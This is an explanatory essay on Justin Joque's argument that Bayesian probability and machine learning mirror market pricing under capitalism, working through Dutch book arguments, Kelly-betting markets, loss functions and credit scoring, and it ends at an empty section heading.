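# Justin Joque's argument that Bayesian inference and machine learning mirror market valuation

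## Joque's claim and the ideas behind it

In *Revolutionary Mathematics* (2022), Justin Joque, a librarian and media theorist at the University of Michigan, examines the statistics behind machine learning and what it has in common with capitalism. He starts from the predictions that computers now make about people, such as who will repay a loan, who will click on an advertisement, and whose benefit claim is fraudulent. He argues that the reasoning behind these predictions resembles the workings of a market. In his account, a probability is like a price, and the people who run predictive systems care less about whether a prediction is true than about what they can earn by acting on it. He takes his theory of markets from Karl Marx and his theory of probability from a long dispute among twentieth-century statisticians.

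### How the book came about

Joque is a visualization librarian at the University of Michigan. He has a master's degree in information science from there and a doctorate in communications and media studies from the European Graduate School. His first book, *Deconstruction Machines*, was about writing and cyberwar. His argument about statistics began as joint work with John Cheney-Lippold, a scholar of digital culture also at Michigan. *Infidel Mathematics* (2018) outlined a book they planned to write together. They observed that one school of statistics was giving way to another, and they called this change "a revolution in production", comparable to what Taylorism, the timing and subdividing of factory work, had done to industry.

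Their title alludes to Bishop Berkeley, who in 1734 addressed an attack on the calculus to "an infidel mathematician". Berkeley complained that the calculus gave right answers on foundations nobody could justify. Joque kept the infidel mathematician in the 2022 book as an example of mathematics that works without secure foundations.

By the spring of 2019, Joque had published a version of the argument, *Chances Are*, in the magazine Real Life. The book followed three years later. He is the sole author of both, though the book's publisher, Verso Books, still advertises it with a phrase from the 2018 outline, which called statistical methods the "organizational backbone of contemporary capitalism".

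Joque admired the literature on biased algorithms, including Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and the work of Virginia Eubanks. But he told Talia Baroncelli, in an interview also titled *Revolutionary Mathematics*, that it seemed to leave out how algorithms get the power to decide in the first place. Employers, lenders and landlords sorted people unfairly long before they had software, so fixing the software would leave much of the problem in place. He also had in mind a Michigan computer system that wrongly cut tens of thousands of people off unemployment benefits. He told Lydia Nobbs in the journal Public Seminar in 2022 that the fact that the algorithm was wrong doesn't help someone who has lost those benefits and can't buy food.

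### Two meanings of probability

Statisticians largely agree on the rules for calculating with probabilities. They disagree about what a probability is.

For a frequentist, a probability is the share of times an outcome occurs in a long run of repeated trials. If about half of 10,000 coin flips come up heads, the probability of heads is about 50%. A strict frequentist will not give a probability to the next flip by itself, because a single flip has no long run.

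A 70% chance of rain tomorrow is harder for a frequentist to explain than a coin flip, because tomorrow happens only once. The frequentist has to imagine a series of days like tomorrow, which statisticians call a reference class, and ask on what share of them it rains. Somebody has to choose whether that class is, say, days in the same month or only those with the same air pressure, and the choice affects the answer. Joque points out in the Real Life essay that even the coin raises this difficulty, since one could count every flip of the coin or only the flips by a certain person in certain weather. He concludes that the objective theory of probability contains a subjective decision.

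The other school defines probability as a degree of belief. Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025), in *Situated Bayes*, describe it as an agent's confidence and the grounds that confidence might rest on. The agent can be a person or a computer system. Under this definition, the next coin flip, what happens tomorrow and a scientific hypothesis can all have probabilities.

Joque's favourite example is a website deciding which advertisement to show. He told Baroncelli that there is "no frequentist way" to say that you have a 2% chance of clicking on this ad, whereas a system that uses degrees of belief can assign the 2% to you at this moment and revise it when you do or don't click. This is a little too strong, because a frequentist can count how often visitors of a certain kind clicked and report 2% as the rate for that kind of visitor. The company would probably show the same ad either way.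 The two schools therefore differ more in philosophy than in practice, which matters for judging how much of the machine-learning business depends on the subjective reading of probability.

One drawback of degrees of belief, which Joque emphasizes, is that a single outcome can't refute them unless they are 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast isn't refuted, because it also gave a 40% chance of a dry day. A long record can still show that the forecasts are inaccurate, for example if it rained on only three in ten of the days given a 60% chance, but checking the record means counting frequencies again. Judging a degree of belief about a single event therefore requires another standard, which Joque finds in betting and the market.

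### Bayes' theorem and ten heads in a row

Bayesian inference is the procedure for revising a degree of belief when evidence comes in. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister, and its rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is averaged over every hypothesis, each weighted by its prior.

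Joque gives the example of a person who believes a coin is fair, sees ten heads in a row and begins to wonder. To put numbers on this, suppose you have a 1% suspicion that the coin has two heads and are otherwise sure that it is fair. A two-headed coin is certain to give ten heads, while a fair coin does so with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. The overall probability of ten heads is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1,024, or about 0.011. Dividing 0.01 by that figure gives 0.91, so the ten flips have raised your suspicion from 1% to 91%.

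The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds that the coin is two-headed start at 1 to 99, and each head doubles the first number because a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads. After six heads the odds are 64 to 99, a probability still below one half. A seventh head raises them to 128 to 99, and after ten heads they are 1,024 to 99. A single tail at any point would reduce the probability that the coin is two-headed to zero.

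The starting point matters, and then it matters less. Someone who put the chance of a trick coin at one in a million would be at only 0.1% after the same ten heads, but just past one half after twenty and at 99.9% after thirty. Joque has this in mind when he says that subjective probabilities grow more objective as data accumulate: people who began far apart end up close together. (A person whose prior was exactly zero never moves at all.)

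His worked example in Real Life is a drug test for cyclists. The test catches 98% of dopers and wrongly flags 3% of clean riders, and we believe that 5% of the field is doping. Of 1,000 riders, 49 of the 50 dopers and about 28 of the 950 clean riders test positive. A rider who tests positive therefore has a 63% chance of being a doper, far lower than most people would guess. If only 1% of riders dope, the chance falls to about 25%.

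Frequentists and Bayesians both accept the rules that Bayes' theorem follows from, and a frequentist would do the same calculation if the 5% came from a thorough survey of the sport. They disagree when the 5% is what Joque calls "a gut feeling", or when the 1% about the coin is a mere suspicion. A Bayesian will put such a number into the formula and let the data correct it, but a frequentist won't. Since the correction is a fixed calculation, a computer can repeat it for every visitor and every page view without anyone designing an experiment. Joque thinks this is why the subjective theory, oddly, turned out to be easier to automate.

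### Objectification

Joque takes the idea of objectification from Marx. He uses the word for the process by which things such as prices and scores come to manage relations between people, not in its everyday sense of treating a person as a thing. Joque calls objectification "a theory of how objects think, remember and work for us" in a passage from his book that Taylor Hines quotes in Damage's *Meet the New Math, Same as the Old Math*.

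Joque's plainest example is a cup of coffee priced at three dollars. Many people's decisions about wages, rent, beans and milk went into that price, but the customer meets it as a fact about the coffee. You can't reply that it is only worth $1.50 to you. At the airline desk, a computer is in charge. Your flight is cancelled, and the agent is sympathetic but says the system won't allow any change. Somebody decided to build the system that way, but that person isn't at the desk, and arguing won't get you onto another plane.

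The credit score comes closest to Joque's subject because it is a price-like number produced by a statistical prediction. He calls it "totally made-up", yet anyone who wants a mortgage has to borrow and repay in ways that raise it. In the book, as quoted by Damage, he goes further and says that the accuracy of credit reports matters less than their power to create a world that fits them, by limiting who gets capital.

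Joque told Nobbs that people encode social relations in objects, which then keep those relations going. He does not think objects have minds, and he does not oppose objectification as such. It is often a relief, since nobody could work out afresh what everything ought to cost. The trouble comes when people's decisions "cease to appear as decisions", a phrase of Joque's quoted in *Is There an Alternative to Algorithmic Capitalism?* (Muldoon, 2022).

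The book's central comparison is between value and probability. Both are, as Joque told Nobbs, "real, but not material, not physical". A chemist cannot find the value in a piece of cloth and, leaving quantum mechanics aside, a physicist cannot find the 70% in tomorrow's weather. Joque calls value and probability metaphysical supplements, meaning things people add to the physical world in order to act in it. They are not illusions, because they have effects, and those effects continue even when people recognise that value and probability are not physical.

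A frequentist would object that the share of heads in 10,000 flips is as physical as anything one can count, so denying that probability is physical already half assumes the subjective view. Joque can answer that somebody had to choose the reference class, but that makes the probability only partly a matter of choice. A second objection is that a price binds the customer because the shop will not sell the coffee for less, while a 70% chance of rain binds nobody. A probability binds people only when an institution acts on it, as a lender does with a credit score. Joque more or less grants this when he speaks of the legal and state power that enforces algorithmic decisions, but it means the likeness between value and probability cannot explain the power of algorithms without those institutions.

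### Three claims

In an excerpt from the book, Joque (2022), in *Technology has been turned against humanity's very survival*, describes machine learning as "analogous" to capitalism and also "metaphysically tied" to it. An analogy needs only a likeness. A tie needs a reason why the two go together, and Joque offers several, which are easier to judge apart:

1. Probability has the form of a price. To believe that something is 60% likely is to think a ticket paying one dollar if it happens is worth 60 cents, and Joque holds that the rules of probability can be derived from the wish to avoid a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.
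2. Statistics has moved from seeking truth to seeking payoff. Many Bayesians, he writes in Real Life, ask whether it is "profitable to act as if it were true", and he traces the change through the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, Egon Pearson and Leonard Savage.
3. The Bayesian turn in statistics and machine learning belongs to the same history as the present form of capitalism. As Taylor and Ford made the production of goods automatic, the Bayesian revolution is doing the same for the production of knowledge.

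These claims can be true or false independently, so testing them separately at least shows which ones hold. The claim about prices concerns the mathematics of betting, so if it is true, it is also true in a socialist economy. The claim about payoff could be right without Bayesian methods, since Neyman and Pearson were frequentists. The historical claim is weaker if machine learning owes little to Bayesian methods. Joque and Cheney-Lippold saw this problem early and conceded in a footnote to their outline that machine learning is often not wholly Bayesian. In his review, *On Revolutionary Mathematics*, the sociologist David Beer found the book "suggestive rather than conclusive" because its connections between the mathematics and the social structure are so thin.

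Joque calls the capitalism he describes "informational capitalism", in which data and knowledge are main sources of profit, both in the book and in conversation. In the 2018 outline, he and Cheney-Lippold also apply "neoliberal" to algorithmic culture and to the university. Other terms come from other people. Baroncelli asked him about "financialization", the growing role of financial markets and of valuing things by their expected returns, and he broadly agreed with her but did not use the term. He does not call capitalism "speculative" or "financialized" in either interview, in the Real Life essay or in the 2018 outline. "Algorithmic capitalism" is Muldoon's phrase, and Süß (2022), in *Revolutionary Mathematics and Democratic Dreams*, summarizes Joque as saying that statistics now reflects the world "as it is profitable". These distinctions affect what counts as evidence, because a company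 that hoards data supports a claim about informational capitalism but is little evidence for one about finance.

Joque thinks the Bayesians made an important discovery, because their work exposes a link between knowledge and economics that was there all along. The epidemiologist Abby Cartus wrote in Closed Form's *Lies, damn lies, statistics, and Verso books* (2024) that, three chapters into his book, she feared it was heading for "Bayesian statistics = capitalism = bad". Joque rejects that reading outright, and had already told Baroncelli that he does not regard Bayesian methods as "bad bourgeois statistics" in need of replacement. He does not want to return to frequentism either, which he called "broken and untenable" in 2019. He told Nobbs that the political economy in which statistics operates is what has to change.

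## How a probability can be read as a price

If you think rain is 60% likely, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't is worth 60 cents to you, because that is its average payout. You should be willing to buy it for up to that price and to sell it for anything more. You can also work backwards by finding the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket and treating that price as your degree of belief. Alan Hajek, a philosopher of probability, says that his degree of belief in heads is one half and that he values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

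Polymarket, an online exchange, sells such tickets. As *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) explains, every "Yes" ticket on a basketball game has a matching "No" ticket, and one dollar of digital currency backs each pair. Only one of the two can pay out, so their prices should add up to a dollar.

### A sure loss on the weather

Joque gave Baroncelli the example of someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost $1.30 together and only one will pay out, so the person loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two probabilities were 30% and 40%, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from the person for 70 cents and collect the dollar.

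Breaking other rules of probability also costs money. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example with two outcomes that cannot both happen. Someone prices a ticket on one at 40p, a ticket on the other at 20p, and a ticket on "either of them" at 50p. A bookmaker sells this person the two separate tickets for 60p and buys the combined ticket from them for 50p. The payouts cancel, so the person loses 10p.

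By the Dutch book theorem, whenever a set of betting prices breaks the rules of probability, some combination of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices obey the rules. This is because, by your own probabilities, each bet at your own price has an average gain of zero. Averages add up, so the whole set does too, which would be impossible if it lost money in every case.

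Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who developed the argument in the 1930s, called prices that pass this test coherent. The test is weak, since someone who gives rain a 1% chance during a monsoon passes it if they also give dry weather 99%.

Joque concludes from the Dutch book argument that probability and statistics are "founded on this idea of the market and on the exchange of contracts". He calls this link internal to distinguish it from the external fact that companies and governments use statistics to make money.

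The theorem is about prices, so applying it to beliefs requires further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that people with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet. They might also profit, since a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give them a sure gain. Hajek calls this a "Czech book". To fix this, he assumes that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones, so that coherent people take sure gains too.

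The price someone will pay for a bet also depends on how much the money matters to them. Someone with only one pound might sensibly refuse to stake 40p on an even chance of winning a pound, because losing would hurt more than winning would help. For such reasons, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects the definition of belief as a betting price as "indefensible", although it then repairs the argument by imagining someone with the same beliefs who cares only about money.

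Prices in real markets can be incoherent too. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from Polymarket prices that were inconsistent within one market or across related ones. This finding could support Joque's argument, because traders who seek such profits also push prices back towards coherence.

No such traders correct a language model's forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a test of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, on 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. Bets against its forecasts would have made a sure profit averaging about 0.2% of the money staked. The profit was at least 0.1% in 48 of the 100 cases, while rounding could explain no more than 0.005%. These profits are small, but they show that a machine can produce incoherent probabilities.

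### Updating as price formation

The argument so far covers only beliefs held at one time. You could have coherent beliefs on Monday and quite different coherent beliefs on Tuesday, for no reason, and no set of bets placed on a single day would guarantee you a loss. Defending Bayes' theorem as a rule for changing beliefs requires bets placed at different times. David Lewis devised the argument that uses such bets, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis.

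An example from Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, involves three bets. Suppose you think that a piece of evidence has a 20% chance of turning up and that, if it does, a certain hypothesis will be 50% likely. You nevertheless plan to raise the hypothesis to 60% when you see the evidence. The bookmaker exploits this plan as follows:

1. You pay 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if the evidence turns up.
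2. You sell the bookmaker, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the hypothesis is true. The sale is off if the evidence doesn't turn up.
3. If the evidence does turn up, you buy the same dollar ticket back at your new price of 60 cents.

If the evidence doesn't appear, you lose the 2 cents. If it does, you gain 8 cents on the first ticket but lose 10 cents by selling low and buying high, for the same net loss of 2 cents. Philosophers still dispute what this proves. Gallow argues that such arguments are invalid, because a ban on sure losses can conflict with the view that new beliefs should depend only on earlier beliefs and the evidence.

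*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows a closer match between updating and price formation. The paper was written to compare a market's forecasts with those of its best trader. Joque doesn't use it as evidence, but its result is the strongest formal support for the idea that Bayesian updating works like a market.

They assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For someone who thinks an event has probability p, when a ticket on it costs m and m is below p, that fraction is

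(p − m) / (1 − m)

Someone who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies uses the same rule to buy tickets against it. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Ann and Bob each have 50 cents to bet on an event. Ann believes its probability is 0.8, and Bob believes it is 0.4. The price is 0.60. Ann stakes half her money, 25 cents, on the event, and Bob stakes a third of his, about 17 cents, against it. If the event happens, Ann collects Bob's stake and now has two thirds of the money. When they bet on the next event of the same kind, with their beliefs unchanged, the price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or 0.667.

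Now forget the money and treat Ann and Bob as two hypotheses about how often the event happens, each with a prior of one half. After the event has happened once, Bayes' theorem gives Ann's hypothesis 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.60, which is two thirds. The two formulas match term by term:

new share of wealth = old share × belief / price

posterior = prior × probability of the evidence under the hypothesis / overall probability of the evidence

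Money has moved from the worse forecaster to the better one, and the market has updated as a single Bayesian would, even though neither Ann nor Bob has learned anything. A bettor who was certain that the event wouldn't happen would lose everything, just as the probability of a hypothesis that rules out the evidence drops to zero.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market in which 100 such bettors, with equal wealth and fixed beliefs scattered at random between 0 and 1, bet on an event whose true probability was one half. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, bettors with beliefs near two thirds held most of the money, and the distribution of money fitted the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly. They also proved a limit on how much worse the market's forecasts can be than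 the best bettor's, which holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. Each forecast is given a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The market's total penalty can never exceed the best bettor's by more than the logarithm of one over that bettor's starting share of the wealth. With 100 equally wealthy bettors, the excess is at most 4.6, however long the betting goes on.

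The match depends on the Kelly rule, which many real bettors find too risky, so they stake only a fixed fraction of what it recommends (fractional Kelly betting). If Ann and Bob each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price would still start at 0.60, but after the event it would rise only to 0.613, instead of the 0.667 given by Bayes' theorem. In a second simulation, with 100 bettors staking a fifth, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. The price was weighted too heavily toward recent rounds, and wealth stayed more spread out than the Bayesian posterior.

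Even where the match is exact, it shows only that a certain kind of market follows Bayes' rule. Joque needs a reason to think that Bayesian reasoning is fundamentally a market. Natural selection follows the same formula, with a variety's share of the population in place of wealth and its reproductive success in place of belief, but that is no reason to conclude that statistics is founded on natural selection.

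### Probabilities made from prices

In financial mathematics, you can calculate probabilities from prices without knowing what anyone believes. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, a ticket pays $1 if the share rises, and you can borrow money without interest. You can match the ticket's payout by buying one thirtieth of a share for $3.33, using $3 of borrowed money and 33 cents of your own. If the share rises, your piece is worth $4 and you have $1 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, your piece is worth $3 and you have nothing left. The ticket must therefore also cost 33 cents, or someone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the other and keep the difference. A ticket that pays $1 if the share falls must cost 67 cents, so the two prices add up to $1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1.

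A Dutch book gives the bookmaker a riskless profit of this kind, which traders call arbitrage. The general result is the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which mathematicians developed between 1979 and 1998. Roughly, a market offers no arbitrage if and only if there is a set of probabilities under which every asset's price is the average of its future payoffs.

The work of jobbers, who were dealers on the London markets, also answers the complaint that nobody can force you to bet on your beliefs. They had to quote a buying price and a selling price before they knew whether the customer wanted to buy or sell, so a jobber who quoted too high could end up buying at the inflated price. Jobbers routinely took either side of a bet at posted odds, an arrangement that sounds artificial in a philosophy paper.

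The 33-cent price does not measure how likely traders think a rise is, though. They might all think the share as likely to rise as to fall and still pay only $100 for it because they dislike risk, and the ticket would still cost 33 cents. Share prices also don't always determine a single price for the ticket. If a $2 share might go to $3, stay at $2 or fall to $1, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rises can cost anything between zero and 50 cents without creating an arbitrage. These results support the claim that prices that allow no arbitrage have the form of probabilities. Joque argues in the opposite direction, from probabilities to prices, so it matters whether people can arrive at the rules of probability without a market.

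### Probability without bets

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox started from a few demands on reasoning. The plausibility of a statement should be a single number, and the plausibility of its denial should be determined by that number. The plausibility of two statements together should depend only on the plausibility of the first and that of the second given the first. Different ways of working out the same question should give the same answer. Cox showed that, under some technical conditions, any numbers that meet these demands can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability.

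In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued for coherent beliefs on the basis of accuracy, without relying on bets. One way to measure accuracy is to take each belief's squared distance from the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't, and add the results. A lower total is better. The person who believed in rain at 60% and in dry weather at 70% scores 0.65 if it rains and 0.45 if it stays dry. Beliefs of 45% and 55% would have scored 0.605 and 0.405. The incoherent beliefs were therefore needlessly inaccurate, since these alternatives are closer to the truth whether or not it rains.

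Joque grants that there are other ways to reach the rules of probability. He told Baroncelli that the Dutch book is one of the "enduring ways" people reach them, which is a more modest claim than that the rules are founded on the market. His best reply is the historical one that betting was central to the subjective interpretation developed by de Finetti and Savage, which Joque and Cheney-Lippold said in 2018 was their focus. He could add that somebody has to choose how heavily to penalize each error, and that this choice is already an economic decision. But a penalty for inaccuracy needs no buyer or seller, and a claim about de Finetti's school is narrower than one about all of probability.

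Even de Finetti may not have thought that bets make probabilities what they are. He denied that objective probabilities exist, so he had to explain why people should learn from frequencies. His explanation, which doesn't depend on betting, was that someone who thinks the order of a series of coin flips makes no difference, and who keeps an open mind, will come to expect heads about as often as heads have already appeared. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti used bets to measure opinions that people already had. De Finetti worried that people don't value money in proportion to its amount, and that a bookmaker gives them reasons to hide what they think. Those worries would make no sense if a belief were only a willingness to bet. In his later work he measured beliefs in a different way.

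*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares a bet to a pair of scales, with the one-pound stake serving as the standard kilogram. The comparison suggests that probability need not be founded on markets just because bets can measure it, as mass is not founded on trade just because grocers weigh flour to sell it.

Joque can reply that flour has a mass whether or not anyone weighs it, while de Finetti's probabilities exist only in people's expectations. He could also cite the French philosopher Jean Cavaillès, quoted in *COLLAPSE VIII*, who held that a judgment of probability "is always a wager". On that view, a bet is more than a way to measure a probability. I think this is right about action, but a wager doesn't require a market. A farmer who sows before the rains is wagering seed on the weather without buying a contract from anyone.

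### From betting to capitalism

Even if probability did rest on betting, betting requires neither wage labour nor capital, and people played dice for money long before there were factories. When Pascal and Fermat worked out the mathematics of chance in 1654, they were trying to divide the stakes fairly when a game stops early. That history ties probability to contracts, as Joque would expect, but such contracts are much older than industrial capitalism.

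Joque's position is flexible here, because he told Baroncelli that the link is with the market "or, at least, political economy". He could also follow Alfred Sohn-Rethel, a German Marxist whom he and Cheney-Lippold quote, who traced abstract thought to coinage and trade in ancient Greece. Capitalism would then have spread a habit of mind that exchange had already created. This position is coherent, but it makes exchange the source of probability and capitalism only one of its settings. It fits Joque's hopes rather well, since in a passage that Damage quotes, he calls for "new modalities of exchange" that would allow calculation "outside and beyond capitalism".

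The ticket is also a poor model for much of what capitalists own. A ticket on rain is worth either a dollar or nothing by tomorrow night, and everyone can see which. De Finetti, on Berkovitz's reading, allowed probabilities only for events that someone can verify. There is no date on which the price of a house is proved right, or the price of a share in a company that may last a century. One can bet that the house will sell for more than $300,000 by June, but that bet is settled by another price. Joque's best answer is that the predictions he cares about most can be verified, since a user clicks on the advertisement or doesn't, and a borrower repays or defaults. The likeness is therefore closer for an advertising system than for the housing market.

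Marx's theory of value creates a further difficulty. For Marx, the value of a commodity depends on the labour that society normally needs to produce it, and he allowed that things such as honour can have a price without having any value. A ticket on rain also seems to have a price but no value. Its price of 60 cents reflects how likely people think rain is, and would be the same if the ticket took no work to print.

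Joque tends not to distinguish price from value, as when he told Nobbs that neither is physical. His best defence is that he is comparing how probabilities and prices work in society, not how they are calculated, and that in both cases people make a number together and then have to live by it. A credit score fits that description well. But it would fit equally well if nobody had ever thought of a Dutch book, so this defence hardly depends on the betting argument.

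## How prediction comes to be judged by payoff

Joque's second claim, which doesn't depend on the betting argument, is that statisticians stopped asking whether a hypothesis is true and began asking about the payoff from believing it. He traced this change for Nobbs from Ronald Fisher through Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to Leonard Savage.

### From evidence to costs

Fisher, whose methods introductory courses still teach, used statistics to gather evidence against chance. In his best-known illustration, a woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Joque retells it in his book, according to Schneiß's German review, *Über die mathematischen Grundlagen des Informationskapitalismus* (2024). The woman gets eight cups, four of each kind, and has to pick out the four with the milk in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser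 would get all four right one time in 70, or 1.4%. If she succeeds, either she can taste the difference or something rather unlikely has happened, so the experiment doesn't prove that she can taste it.

Neyman and Pearson pointed out that a test can be wrong in two ways, by finding an ability that isn't there or by missing one that is. With a fixed number of cups, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common, so someone has to decide which error is worse.

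Joque's example is a steel mill that is 99% sure its steel meets the standard and works the other 1% into its costs. If a bad beam costs the mill $5,000 to fix, it can add $50 to the price of every beam without knowing which ones are bad. Joque thinks this put statistics on firmer ground, because a firm can budget for an error rate but can't obtain certainty. Fisher hated the idea, and he and its proponents, Neyman and Pearson, attacked each other in print for decades. The mill still needs to know its actual error rate, because if 3% of its beams are bad, it has to add $150 per beam to cover the cost.

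In Joque's telling, Savage went further and said that the point of producing knowledge had never really been truth but "which opinions are worth something". That is Joque's paraphrase, given to Nobbs, and it makes Savage sound more commercial than his theory is. In the preface to *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that the subject had scarcely any accepted facts and that he was airing his own opinions. His theory describes a person who must act without knowing how things will turn out. The person assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each result, meaning a number for how much they want it, and chooses the action with the highest average utility. The result they want may be money, but it may equally be a cured patient.

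Joque could make his point with a theorem. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that someone who follows Savage's theory always expects a decision made with more information to be at least as good as one made without it. The information is worth something if it might change what they do. One can therefore calculate the value of knowledge, which depends on the decision it is used to make.

The mathematician Abraham Wald, whose work came between Neyman's and Savage's, had already used a loss function in statistics to measure how serious each error is. The subtitle of *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli's history of this step, describes economic man becoming a Bayesian statistician. That fits Joque's story, although in Giocoli's history economics borrowed from statistics as much as it lent.

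### A claim with a 30% chance of fraud

Suppose a benefits agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a claim is fraudulent. Paying a fraudulent claim costs the agency $100, and wrongly refusing an honest one costs it $10 in paperwork. If p is the probability of fraud, paying costs the agency 100 × p on average and refusing costs it 10 × (1 − p). Refusing is cheaper whenever p is above 10/110, or about 9%. At 30%, paying costs $30 on average and refusing costs $7, so the agency refuses.

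An honest claimant who is refused may lose much more than $10. Suppose the claimant can't pay the rent and loses $1,000 as a result, and the agency counts that loss instead of its own paperwork. On average, refusing the claim now costs $700 and paying it still costs $30. The agency should refuse only if p is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. It therefore pays the claim, although the probability of fraud is still 30%.

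The loss function also determines how much the agency will spend on checking claims. An investigator who could always tell fraud from honesty would save it $7 a claim in the first case and $30 in the second, which are the average costs of acting on the 30% probability alone. An agency that ignores what happens to claimants will therefore refuse more of them and spend less on checking whether it was right. This is good evidence for Joque's view that institutions pay to find out the truth only when they gain financially from it.

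This example is poor evidence for a thesis about Bayesian inference, because the payoff comes from the loss function, whichever school of statistics the agency follows. Bayes' theorem may have produced the 30%, but it doesn't include payoffs. A frequentist could have got the same 30% by counting similar past claims, and would then do the same sums. Wald also had a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. By that rule, the agency refuses when the losses are $100 and $10, and pays when they are $100 and $1,000.

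Joque could reply that even the kinder agency has put a family's rent and its own budget on one scale. His book, as quoted by Schneiß, describes machine learning as a "universal lingua franca of epistemic and economic commensurability". But people weighed such errors against each other long before they had computers, and they did so outside markets. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, which is the same 91%.

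The example also fits what Joque told Baroncelli about reform. He thinks people can use these models for other ends by judging their results differently, for instance by their effect on the climate, though he warns that the tools "smuggle with them" a market-driven view of the world. The example's arithmetic supports his first claim, but the only support it gives the second is its use of a common scale.

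### Knowledge as an asset

If predictions earn money, a company has reason to treat them as property. Joque's main example is Walmart, which in 2004 used sales records from an earlier hurricane to forecast what people in Florida would buy before the next one, and stocked its shops accordingly. The forecast worked without explaining why people bought what they did. Joque argues that the market determines which data such a system collects and what counts as success. He told Nobbs that the danger comes when people later mistake a passing correlation for a lasting truth, and he partly blames this for the return of race science.

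But Walmart made money because the forecast was right. If people had bought something else, the company would have been left with unsold stock. The case shows that a prediction can make money without an explanation, but not that it can do so without being true.

Credit scores come closer to supporting that stronger conclusion because they help create the conditions they describe. Someone with a good score might borrow $10,000 at 5% and owe $500 a year in interest. Someone with a bad score might be charged 25% and owe $2,500. The higher interest makes them more likely to miss a payment, which would then seem to confirm the score. A lender who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

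In two other cases, a company used accurate predictions to deceive regulators. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. Uber's Greyball program, which Muldoon dates to between 2014 and 2017, tried to identify government officials using the app and hide rides from them. More accurate detection helped both companies keep more information from regulators. These are Joque's best examples of companies using knowledge for profit at the expense of truth, although neither depends on a particular theory of probability. In a passage of the book that Muldoon quotes, Joque says that companies now fabricate economic conditions on a scale once associated with Soviet bureaucrats.

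Joque uses the Soviet comparison again in what he calls the "capitalist calculation problem". Free-market economists had argued that socialist planners could not calculate sensibly without market prices. Joque argues that capitalism has a calculation problem too. Statistical methods work best on large, shared collections of data, but a company earns more from data that its rivals don't have, so it keeps the data private. He compares this to the enclosure of common land. He adds that when everyone's data are private, it can be easier to mislead a competitor or spoil their data than to improve one's own.

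The waste can be considerable, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Four companies with equally large and similar collections could halve their random error by pooling them. Competition doesn't always prevent pooling, though. Credit scores exist because rival lenders report their customers' repayments to the same credit bureaus. Joque could answer that the bureaus then sell access to the pool, so the data is still enclosed. But a company that had to share everything might not have bothered to collect the data. Joque identifies a real drawback of private data without showing that it outweighs the benefits.

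This is also the background to his remark that capitalism is "the original machine learning". He told Baroncelli that a market is a complex social network that keeps track of prices, value and labour, and that people then have to respond to what it produces. The price of coffee rises when it sells out and falls when it sits on the shelf. The price comes to reflect thousands of purchases without anybody having a theory of coffee. Similarly, a machine-learning system adjusts its internal numbers after each error until its predictions improve, and its makers may be unable to explain the result.

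The comparison fits how models and markets adjust, and the market of Kelly bettors shows that the two can sometimes match exactly. It fits their aims less well, because engineers choose a loss function and can change it, as the benefits agency could, but nobody chose one for the market as a whole. Joque would probably accept this, since he follows the historian Moishe Postone in saying that capital, rather than capitalists or workers, makes the decisions under capitalism.

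### What the Michigan system did

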